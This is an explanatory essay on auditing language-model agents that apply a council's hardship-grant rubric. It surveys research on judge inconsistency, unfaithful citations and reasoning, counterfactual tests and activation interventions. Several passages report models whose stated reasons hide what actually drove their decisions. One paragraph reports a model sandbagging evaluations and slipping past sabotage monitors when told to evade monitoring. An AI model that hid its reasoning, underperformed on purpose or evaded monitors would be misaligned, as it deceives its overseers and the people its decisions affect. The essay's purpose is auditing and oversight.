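R² also depends on the form of the combining rule. Suppose ordinary code correctly applies the hardship rubric to 16 local applicants, one for each combination of the four criteria, and makes seven grants. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the linear regression reaches an R² of only 0.70 (44/63). Adding the products of pairs of criteria raises it to 0.79 (50/63). The regression therefore still leaves about a fifth of the variance in decisions unexplained, even though the code follows the rubric perfectly.

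The linear R² is below 1 because the rubric uses a pass mark to turn total points into a grant or refusal. A linear regression gives an urgent bill the same small effect for everyone, but under the rubric the bill changes the result for only one combination of the other criteria. If the code output total points instead, the linear R² would be 1.

A model with an adherence of 0.70 can therefore have departed from the rubric many times or never. If the rubric states its combining rule, the auditor should recount the points and ignore R². Otherwise, R² is more useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same cases than as a standalone score. A sharp drop after a change of model would be worth investigating even if nobody knew the correct value.

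### When the scores follow the verdict

High adherence can also be misleading, because the regression shows that the scores and the verdict fit together but not which came first. Suppose the model forms an unfavourable general impression of an applicant and marks her fall in income as "not substantial" to fit the refusal it is about to give. The scores will match the verdict, so adherence will be high even though the criteria had little effect on the decision.

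Feuer, Tseng and colleagues found signs that the criteria in their tests were not being judged independently. In one set-up, the rankings for most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Some correlation is to be expected, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. But scores for completeness and conciseness should differ fairly often, since a longer answer can easily be more complete and less concise. Correlations this high look more like the halo effect that Rao and Callison-Burch tried to avoid by judging each criterion in a separate reading.

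An auditor can test whether the verdict influences the model's judgments on the criteria by asking for those judgments twice, once with a request for a verdict and once without. If "substantial fall in income" goes from met to unmet when the model also has to grant or refuse, the verdict is probably influencing the criterion. The auditor can also have the model judge each criterion separately. When Feuer, Tseng and colleagues did this, the raw scores changed considerably, though the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same. Changes like these matter little if the scores are only used for ranking, but they could alter the decisions of a council that uses a fixed pass mark.

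When code adds up the points, the verdict always matches the judgments on the criteria. Schematic adherence then tells us nothing about the model, because a recount will always give the same verdict. Any flaws in the model's judgment are now in how it judges each criterion. If a general impression of the applicant used to affect the verdict, it can still affect whether the model finds her sister's loans "reasonable" support. It is therefore more important to test whether the judgment on a criterion depends on things that shouldn't affect it.

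### Turning the scale upside down

If 5 means "excellent" and 1 means "poor", swapping the numbers while keeping the descriptions shouldn't change anyone's opinion of a text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, used this to test seven models on five benchmarks, for 35 pairs of judge and benchmark. Each model scored the material on the normal scale, then on the reversed one. The researchers converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale. A model that gives a summary 4 on the normal scale should give it 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4.

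Models' answers also vary when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal scale a second time. They subtracted the rate of agreement after reversal from the rate of agreement between the two normal runs. The difference, which they call the deficit, measures how much disagreement reversal adds to the model's usual inconsistency.

This correction changes the results a good deal. When Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 rated summaries of news articles, 80.8% and 81.9% of their scores were unchanged by the reversal. But Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time on the normal scale, and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's consistency by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about four. An auditor who looked only at the first pair of figures would miss that Gemma is very consistent on the normal scale but also very sensitive to the numbering.

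The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 pairs. In 30 of them, it was above two percentage points, the researchers' margin for practical importance. The largest deficit was 33 percentage points, for Gemma on the benchmark with a ten-point scale, where exact agreement is harder. Larger models did not necessarily do better, as Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

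The test counts only exact matches, so a change from 4 to 3 counts the same as a change from 4 to 1. It also can't show which of the two scores is better. Scales where 1 is the top mark are less common, and people might make mistakes on them too. The results do show that the descriptions alone don't determine the score, although a council assumes they do when it approves them.

The deficit varied by criterion. For six of the seven models rating summaries, it was smallest for consistency, which asks whether the source article supports the summary's claims, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judgments are less affected when the model can check them against something external, though they note that safety, which has fairly explicit criteria, was among the worst affected in another benchmark. If they are right, "has dependants" should be less affected than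 "no reasonable alternative support", because the model can look for children in the documents but has to decide for itself what is reasonable.

The hardship rubric uses yes-or-no criteria, which the study didn't test. A council could do a similar test by asking in some runs whether the applicant has reasonable alternative support and in others whether she lacks it. The two answers should always be opposites.

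Other details of presentation also affect a model's decisions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten reasoning models under several designs. When the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the rating scale alone shifted their measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they judged whether 600 answers to questions were correct, more detailed prompts cut their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy hardly changed, which is possible because a stricter judge can make about as many mistakes as a lenient one, but different mistakes. If a grant system gets 10 of 100 applications wrong, its accuracy is 90% whether those are 10 undeserved grants or 10 undeserved refusals, but the difference matters greatly to the applicants.

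### The other criteria in the prompt

A model's judgment about dependants shouldn't change because the same prompt also asks about an urgent bill. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this by having models judge each criterion alone and then all of them together, and calls any change in the judgments "rubric interference". It also describes tests that compare smaller and larger sets of criteria, change their order, or add irrelevant ones from other cases.

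Their hardest material came from HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They used at most ten criteria per conversation, each either met or unmet. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of individual criteria, but on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, since all the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation unchanged.

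The gap between 88.7% and 36% arises mostly because each extra criterion adds another chance for a judgment to change. With the hardship rubric's four scored criteria, the same rate would leave about 62% of applications with an identical set of judgments (0.887⁴), if the changes were independent. Not every change would alter the decision. An applicant with eight points would still get her grant after losing any one criterion, but an applicant with exactly five would not.

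Marks matched less often on finer scales. When the models marked answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen3-32B gave the same mark 72% of the time, and all the marks for an answer matched in 25% of cases. Even on a benchmark with three criteria, all the marks matched in only 41% of cases.

The researchers treat the separate judgments as the better ones because they are stable. But stable judgments can still be wrong, as when a model overlooks children mentioned by their first names every time. Sometimes one criterion should also affect another. An allowance of £200 a month from a sister may be reasonable support for a single person but far too little for a family of four. If the council wants the model to take this into account, the rubric should state that support must be judged in relation to household size. The model can then apply that rule without seeing the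 other criteria.

### Predicting the verdict without reading the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's verdicts can be predicted from the wording of the criteria alone. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, old model, judge chatbots' answers against HealthBench criteria and a smaller set of criteria for research questions. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion, without seeing the question or the answer. Even after the researchers adjusted for one verdict being more common than the other, the classifier did better than chance, and some of its scores exceeded 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

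This is less worrying than it sounds, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A classifier could learn that chatbots usually fail criteria requiring an exact starting dose and usually pass those requiring a polite tone. It would then predict even a perfectly careful judge's verdicts fairly well. Likewise, anyone can guess that most applicants to a council scheme will meet the criterion "lives in the local area".

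Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to address this problem. In the first, another small model wrote two answers for each of about 500 medical conversations, one that met a given criterion and one that violated it. The verdict should have differed between the two answers, and it did in 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, using 1,000 conversations. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers written by one chatbot and 32.2% for answers written by another.

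These results are very poor, but some of the apparent failures may come from flaws in the experiment. The model that wrote the contrasting answers may not always have produced a real contrast, and the researchers describe only a qualitative check. Reversing a criterion can also leave the correct verdict unchanged. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor." Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the cause isn't a limit on the model's capacity, but their experiments can't rule that out because they used only one judge, with seven billion parameters.

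The method is more useful to a council than the numbers are. An auditor can take an application that meets the income criterion, replace the payslips with ones that show no fall, and check that the judgment changes. She can then restore the payslips and change the criterion to its exact opposite, "income has not fallen substantially". If the model still answers "met", it is responding to something other than the criterion and the evidence. She should include cases near the boundary as well as obvious ones, because a model may correctly judge a fall from £1,900 to nothing but judge an 18% fall inconsistently.

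### Rules about procedure

An agent usually has to follow a procedure as well as apply criteria. The council might require it to ask for missing payslips, wait 14 days for a reply, check the income criterion against six months of pay, and pass the file to a caseworker if the applicant mentions domestic violence. A regression of verdicts on criterion scores does not show whether the agent followed these steps. An agent that never asked for the missing payslips could still mark income as "unmet", add up the points correctly, refuse the application, and score perfectly on schematic adherence.

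Errors also accumulate over a long procedure. If an agent follows each of ten instructions 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will complete the whole procedure correctly in about 82% of cases (0.98¹⁰). Real lapses are seldom independent, since an agent that misreads a file at the start may then skip several steps. The auditor therefore needs to check the sequence of actions in each case against the council's procedure, using the system's logs of what the agent opened and sent. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a plain model judge missed many safety violations, which is a reason not to leave this check to another model reading a transcript.

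### What the remedies change

Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents interference because the prompt no longer contains the other criteria. The council would pay for four or more model calls per application instead of one, but this expense is small compared with the harm of a wrong refusal. Separate calls don't address a hidden cut-off or a preference for polished letters.

A cheaper alternative, tested in the interference study, is to train a model so that its joint judgments resemble its separate ones. This worked well in some settings. On the scientific questions, the share of answers for which a small model's marks all matched rose from 22% to 59%. But for Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations, that share stayed at 36%, and agreement on individual criteria fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The training also requires access to the model's weights, which a council that rents its model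 from a supplier won't have.

To reduce the effect of a scale's numbering, Kim and colleagues average the score from the normal scale with the score from a reversed scale, converted back to the normal one. Compared with a single normal run, this brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 tests and raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on pairs of answers. Most gains were small. For example, when Gemma rated summaries, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.394 to 0.408. The comparisons set two runs against one, so they don't separate the benefit of reversing the scale from the benefit of averaging two runs.

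A majority vote over repeated runs helps with random errors, but models often repeat their mistakes. If a model judges a criterion correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs will be right 89.6% of the time. The models in the interference study, however, gave the same verdict on repeated runs at least 98% of the time, so three votes on the same joint prompt would nearly always produce the same verdict, with the same interference. Varying the order of the criteria, or their wording without changing the meaning, is more likely to produce split votes where the judgment is fragile. The council could send those applications to a caseworker instead of letting the majority decide.

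The 2026 paper by Feuer and colleagues proposes measuring how far a model's scores move in response to irrelevant changes, such as different formatting, then pulling the scores towards the middle of the scale and adding random noise. This gives a mathematical guarantee that changes of the measured kind will rarely shift the results by more than a chosen amount. On Arena-Hard Auto, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The paper mentions judging someone's suitability for a loan as a possible use. That seems a bad idea near a pass mark, where the added noise could lead a council to refuse a qualified applicant without being able to give her a reason. The paper also acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy.

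A council can also require the model to quote the evidence for each judgment. Ordinary code can check that the quoted words appear in the applicant's documents, which catches invented evidence, and a caseworker can quickly see whether they are relevant to the criterion. A judgment of "no dependants" is harder to support because there may be no sentence to quote, and the caseworker would need the list of documents the agent opened. A correct quotation from the payslips also does not show which cut-off the model used for "substantial".

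## Are the reasons the model cites the ones that moved its decision?

An agent can quote the right payslip and cite the right criterion, yet have decided for some other reason. The trading agent SHARP has this problem. Chen and colleagues call its list of applied rules a "self-reported attribution" because the model, not a rules engine, makes the adjustments.

SHARP's attribution agent uses these lists to find the rules behind a loss. If the model cited the rule on recent price movements but didn't use it to form its estimate, the system could rewrite a rule that had nothing to do with the loss. Chen and colleagues expect misapplied rules to show up as mismatches between a rule and its outcome. But nobody could use such mismatches to trace a loss to a consideration that the model used but didn't list.

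### Why a correct citation proves little

Suppose the council's agent approves a hardship grant and writes "substantial fall in income; has dependants". The file shows a 40% fall and two children, so the citation is correct. But a model that has read the rubric and the file could write the same words even if a polished letter had tipped its decision. The rubric makes a false account easier to write by supplying a short list of acceptable reasons.

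Researchers have measured a similar problem in chatbots that look up documents and cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on the document. Up to 57% of the citations tested were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) explains that the model writes its answer first, then cites whichever passage looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. Extra training that rewarded correct answers didn't help, and one of the three agents trained this way did slightly worse than the model it came from.

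These figures concern citations of documents, so they can't be read as error rates for citations of rules. With a rubric of four criteria, a citation is more easily correct by luck, since most successful applicants meet at least two of the criteria.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can leave out what influenced the decision, even though it comes before the decision and so looks like better evidence than a citation added at the end. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and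 Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the finding as models rationalising answers that they took from superficial cues.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the same idea to newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning often mentioned it in less than a fifth of these cases; *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the range as 1–20%. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size.

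Hint tests are artificial, and they can only measure disclosure when the model uses the hint. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies each answer with different arguments. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

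There is also evidence in favour of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that if an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short profiles of people and asked, for example, whether each person had heart disease or would soon leave their job. A second model then predicted the first one's answer about a similar person, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

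(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Explanations from a model of another family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5, were slightly less useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So a model's explanation of its own answer seems to contain some information that an outsider couldn't work out from the answer.

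But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation was that it shouldn't intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men. An explanation like this is clear and reasonable but misleads the reader about what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues point out that their score is an average, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. An auditor could use stated reasons to get a rough picture of how the council's agent behaves, but an applicant who appeals needs to know the reason for one decision.

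Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, or how well someone can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall, but it concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

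*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains why no single test of the reasoning is enough. A model may settle on its answer first, then write reasoning that fits it. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can expose the first problem with planted hints, but to look for the other two they have to damage or reword the reasoning and see whether the answers get worse.

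Sabotage tests are weak evidence about grant decisions, where the model has no instruction to hide anything. The council may simply be unable to see the model's full reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reason to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied decisions much closer to the council's. They had models screen real CVs for interviews and changed only the signals of race and gender, such as the candidate's name. Every prompt used one of four wordings to tell the model not to discriminate. In a simple setting, with little more than the CV and the instructions, this kept the differences in interview rates close to zero.

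Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared once the prompt included details that a real employer might add: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates, for example, grew from 2 points to 11 when the prompt described Meta. Whenever there was a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

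The gaps were hard to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasons first removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. An auditor therefore has to test the agent with the council's full prompt and the output format it uses in practice. Asking for explanations only for the audit could change the decisions she wants to explain.

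Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any of the biased conditions. They also looked at Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when the demographic signal did, and the reasoning never acknowledged the signal. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance wouldn't consistently favour one group.

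These models are now old, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders. The result still matters for rubrics because the prompt prohibited discrimination, the models' decisions discriminated anyway, and the stated reasons did not reveal it. An auditor who read only the instructions and explanations would have passed the system.

### The deletion test

An auditor who can't rely on the model's account can change the rubric and see how the decisions change. In a deletion test, she removes one criterion, reruns the cases, and compares the decisions that change with those that should change under the rubric. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used a similar method on texts, checking models' explanations partly by redaction, and found that their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task.

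Suppose the council's agent has approved 100 grants, and 80 of them cite a substantial fall in income. The auditor deletes that criterion and leaves the threshold at five points. Of those 80 applicants, 70 had scored 5, 6 or 7. Without the three points for income they have 2, 3 or 4, so they should lose their grants. The other ten met every criterion and had scored 8. They still have 5, so they should keep theirs. The remaining 20 applicants had dependants, no other support and an urgent bill. They scored 5 without any points for income, so the deletion shouldn't affect them.

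| Grants | Number | Reversals the rubric predicts | Reversals in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite income, 5 to 7 points | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| Cite income, 8 points | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't cite income, 5 points | 20 | 0 | 6 |

In the first row, 25 people kept grants that they should have lost. The model may have approved them because of something else, such as a moving letter, and cited income because the rubric listed it. Or it may still count the lost income, since most people would think it relevant to hardship whether or not a rubric mentions it. The citation would then be true, but the model would be following its own idea of hardship. Or the model may have become more generous on the other criteria and now find that someone has no reasonable support when before it found that they did. The auditor can check this last possibility if the agent records its judgment on each criterion. Whichever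 explanation is right, the council has less control than it thinks, because it deleted part of its policy and 25 of the 70 decisions that depended on that part stayed the same.

The six reversals in the last row show the opposite problem. The model didn't cite income for these applicants, yet they lost their grants when the income criterion was removed. Perhaps their pay had fallen by 12%, which the model didn't call "substantial" but which made it more likely to decide that they had no other support. If so, the citations left out a factor that affected the decisions.

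Some decisions would change even if the auditor altered nothing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model's answers and explanations can both vary between identical runs, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. The auditor should first rerun the 100 applications under the original rubric. If three become refusals, a similar error rate would explain about two of the 25 surviving grants and less than one of the six reversals. This check is especially important for the last row because she selected only approved applications, so any random change has to be a refusal.

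She should also include some refused applications. The income criterion can only add points, so deleting it should never help anyone. If a refused applicant gets a grant after the deletion, either the result is random or the deletion has changed how the model applies the rest of the rubric.

The test is informative only if the model turns the criteria into a verdict, or at least judges them together. If the model judges each criterion in a separate call and code adds up the points, deleting the income criterion only subtracts three points from everyone who had them. All 70 grants will be reversed and all 20 will stand, even if the model calls a fall in income "substantial" only when the letter is well written.

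### When deletion gives the wrong answer

One objection is that a true reason can make no difference to the result. The ten applicants with 8 points qualified partly because of their income, but they keep their grants without it because the other three criteria are enough. The auditor can predict this from the hardship rubric, so she doesn't mistake it for a false citation. She couldn't predict it from a rubric that only lists considerations. She can then delete criteria in pairs to see whether income matters. The ten applicants still qualify with 7 points when she deletes only the urgent bill, but deleting the fall in income as well leaves them with 4, which is too few.

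A more serious objection is that deleting text changes more than one rule. The rubric now offers only five points and requires all five, an odd policy that a model might treat as a mistake. The model may also read "reasonable alternative support" differently without an income criterion beside it, just as the judgments in the interference study changed with the other criteria in the prompt. The test itself could have caused some of the 25 unexpected grants and six unexpected refusals.

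The auditor can avoid this problem by changing the facts instead of the rubric. She replaces the payslips of the same 70 applicants with ones that show steady pay, so all 70 should now be refused. If 67 are refused, compared with 45 in the deletion test, the model was using the income evidence. Most of the 25 who kept their grants in the deletion test probably did so because the model went on counting lost income without being told to. If only about 45 are refused again, the citations in the remaining cases were probably false.

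Changing one fact can make it conflict with the rest of the file. If the payslips show steady pay but the letter still describes a cut in hours, the model may refuse because of the contradiction. Mayne and colleagues criticise many earlier tests for edits that produced incoherent cases, including medically inconsistent patients. They also think that changing one fact at a time misses how facts combine. Their alternative is to compare real cases that differ in at most two respects. The council could do this with past applications, though it might not find a close match for an unusual one.

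The auditor can also swap two definitions in the rubric without changing any other words. Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for condition A and 2 points for condition B, and a list below it defines A as a substantial fall in income and B as having dependants. After the swap, dependants earn 3 points and the fall in income earns 2. Only two of the 16 possible combinations of criteria should give a different result. Applicants with a fall in income and no support, but no dependants and no urgent bill, drop from 5 points to 4 and lose their grants. Applicants with dependants and no support, but no fall in income and no urgent bill, rise from 4 to 5 and gain them. If the results don't change, the model isn't using the definitions, or at least not the points attached to them. The prompt's length and the number of criteria stay the same, so they can't explain a difference.

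She can do the same with one definition, first stating that "substantial" means at least 15%, then changing it to at least 30%. After the change, someone whose pay fell by 18% should lose three points, and someone whose pay fell by 40% should lose none.

### Finding reasons that nobody cited

The tests so far concern criteria in the rubric. To test anything else that might influence the agent, such as the style of a letter, the auditor has to edit the application, because there is no criterion to delete. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the search for such influences. One model reads a sample of applications and suggests features that could affect a decision. It then writes two versions of each application, one with more of a suggested feature and one with less, and the model under test decides both.

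The analysis uses only the pairs where the two decisions differ. Suppose the council tries 200 applications in polished and clumsy versions, and 18 pairs get different decisions. If style made no difference, about nine would favour each version. If 14 favour the polished version and four the clumsy one, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. The polished versions win a net 10 more grants in 200, or 5 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter standard because they test many features at once, and some would pass by luck. They count a feature that passes as an unstated influence if the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of its responses to the pairs that differed.

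Tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions found unstated influences in all of them. Two versions of Gemma 3 approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one and said his creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have had no reason to object to it.

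To test the method, the researchers gave a model secret preferences and told it to keep them out of its reasoning. The search found 85% of them. The search can miss any feature that the first model doesn't think of, and its edits often change more than the intended feature. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested features after a quality check found this problem. An unstated influence may also be legitimate. A council might be happy for its agent to favour applicants who enclose more evidence, even if the agent never says so, but the council would need to know about that preference first.

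Mentioning a feature also doesn't show whether it affected the model's decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographic traits, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. The only way to find out whether a trait affected the decision is to change it and compare the decisions.

### Looking inside the model

Some methods examine the model's internal calculations instead of its text. As a language model processes an application, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait such as the applicant's gender from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the model has represented gender in some form, even if gender never appears in its written reasoning.

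Finding an applicant's gender in the model's activations with a probe doesn't show that gender affected the decision. A model that will write "we have considered her application" has to keep track of the pronoun, so a probe might find gender in every file, including those where it made no difference. Similarly, a caseworker may notice that an applicant is a woman and still decide fairly. The probe might also be detecting something correlated with gender, such as a type of job.

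To find out whether the model uses the trait, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open-weight models from their hiring study. They first ran other, artificial examples through each model and averaged its activations for each group, such as men and women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations vary with gender. They then found the midpoint between the groups on that direction, b. While the model read a real CV, they adjusted its activations, v, at every layer:

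v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. If men average 1 and women average 3, the midpoint is 2, and the formula sets every candidate's value to 2 while leaving the activations unchanged in all other directions. The researchers did the same for race.

The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, in the same realistic settings where instructions had failed. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from examples without colleges. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because changing the representation changed the decisions. The college result also supports the suspicion that the models were inferring race from the college. Comparing decisions alone couldn't establish this, because colleges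 also differ in prestige and location.

An intervention can still have unintended effects. When the researchers erased the directions, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, so an auditor could learn nothing about race from their decisions. Moving the activations to the midpoint did less damage, but it still lowered the smaller Gemma 3 model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for Mistral Small. An auditor therefore needs to check that the altered model still decides ordinary cases as before. In the hiring study, average acceptance rates in the settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

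The method also requires the researcher to know which trait to look for and to have full access to the model. A council that rents its model can edit payslips and definitions itself, but it can't see or change the activations, so it would have to rely on the supplier or on an outside evaluator with full access.

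## Is a rubric less transparent when a model applies it than when a person does?

Suppose a council's caseworkers have for years decided for themselves whether a fall in income was "substantial", and nobody has called the scheme opaque. The council can't directly observe how they reason, just as it can't with a model. If it then gives the same rubric to a model, it isn't obvious that applicants lose any transparency.

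### Why a caseworker might be easier to read

The argument that they have lost something rests on four premises:

1. A written rubric is transparent to the extent that a reader can predict decisions from it.
2. Caseworkers share the background that gives the words their meaning, so a reader can predict most of their judgments.
3. When a judgment is surprising, someone can question the caseworker, and she has to answer for it.
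4. A model shares this background only in part, nobody can question it in the same way, and it answers to no one.

If all four are true, a reader learns less about the decisions from the same wording when a model applies it.

The premise about background is the strongest. Hart argued that general words are uncertain in borderline cases, and a caseworker settles those cases using what her colleagues have done, what rent costs locally and what it is like to owe a sister money. She may be strict or lenient, but her colleagues would usually recognise her reading as a possible one. A model may go wrong in ways no colleague would expect. For example, the VA's contract tool flagged the ceiling-lift contract without having found any facts about it, whereas an employee who had only the opening pages would probably have asked for the rest.

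Questioning a caseworker also gives her a reason to keep to her answer. If she tells an applicant that she expects a fall of at least 25%, and then gives the points to someone with an 18% fall, her colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency. A model can give the same answer, but that answer has no effect on the next application unless the council stores it and adds it to later prompts.

The point about accountability is weaker, because although nobody can discipline a model, the council can discipline the manager who chose it and approved the rubric. Responsibility moves to someone further from the case, who may never have seen the applicant's file.

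### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of AI demand more transparency than human decision-makers achieve. Lenders, for example, go partly by first impressions. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent afterwards, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. The paper was in part a response to a House of Lords committee, which had said that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should go into use unless it could fully explain its decisions.

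Zerilli and colleagues think a good explanation identifies the considerations that counted and roughly how much weight each one had. A description of a system's inner workings would usually be too long and technical to help the person affected. They think the required level of transparency should depend on the stakes, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides.

Psychologists have found evidence that people misreport their reasons. Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

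In follow-up experiments, people's reasons were a fair guide to their later choices even when they gave a false account of the first one. Participants who had explained choosing a face they hadn't actually chosen tended to choose that face later. In another study, people who had been misled about their own answer to a policy question often held the new view a week later, especially if they had argued for it. Likewise, a caseworker's explanation for refusing one applicant may be better evidence of how she will treat the next than of why she refused the first. Models' explanations also have some predictive value, as Mayne and colleagues found, but not because explaining a decision commits the model to anything.

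Another argument for machines is that they are easier to test. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) accept in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that algorithms, as organisations now use them, can increase the risk of discrimination. But they argue that an algorithm has to be far more specific than a human decision-maker usually is, which gives investigators more ways to examine it. The same four researchers made this case at length in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018).

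A council that suspects its model of favouring polished letters can rerun an application with a clumsier letter. A caseworker given both versions would recognise the file, and if the council gave them to different caseworkers, it couldn't tell whether the letter or the caseworker had changed the decision. Researchers get round this problem by sending out many fictitious job applications, which can reveal discrimination on average but not why a particular applicant was rejected.

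This argument only partly applies to agents that follow rubrics. Kleinberg and his co-authors were writing about algorithms that an organisation trains for a particular decision, so an investigator can inspect the training data and the outcome the algorithm predicts. A council that rents a general language model can inspect neither. A word like "substantial" is also no more specific in a prompt than in a staff handbook. The council can still change details of a case and rerun it, but only if it has access to the system and the supplier keeps the version fixed. Kleinberg and his co-authors also say the benefit depends on changes to law and regulation.

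Hill answers Zerilli and his co-authors differently in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He is willing to accept that opaque AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. In his view, the demand depends on whether the hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so even their prejudices are fairly predictable. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, and they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot.

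Hill offers no measurements, and his contrast may be too sharp for language models, which learn largely from human writing. People can also disagree widely when they apply the same rule. To judge how far his point applies to rubrics, researchers have to give people and models the same rubric and cases, and measure how much their decisions differ.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but it can be misleading. Suppose a caseworker and a model each judge whether 100 applicants have "no reasonable alternative support". Most applicants have none, so most meet the criterion.

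| | Model: met | Model: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
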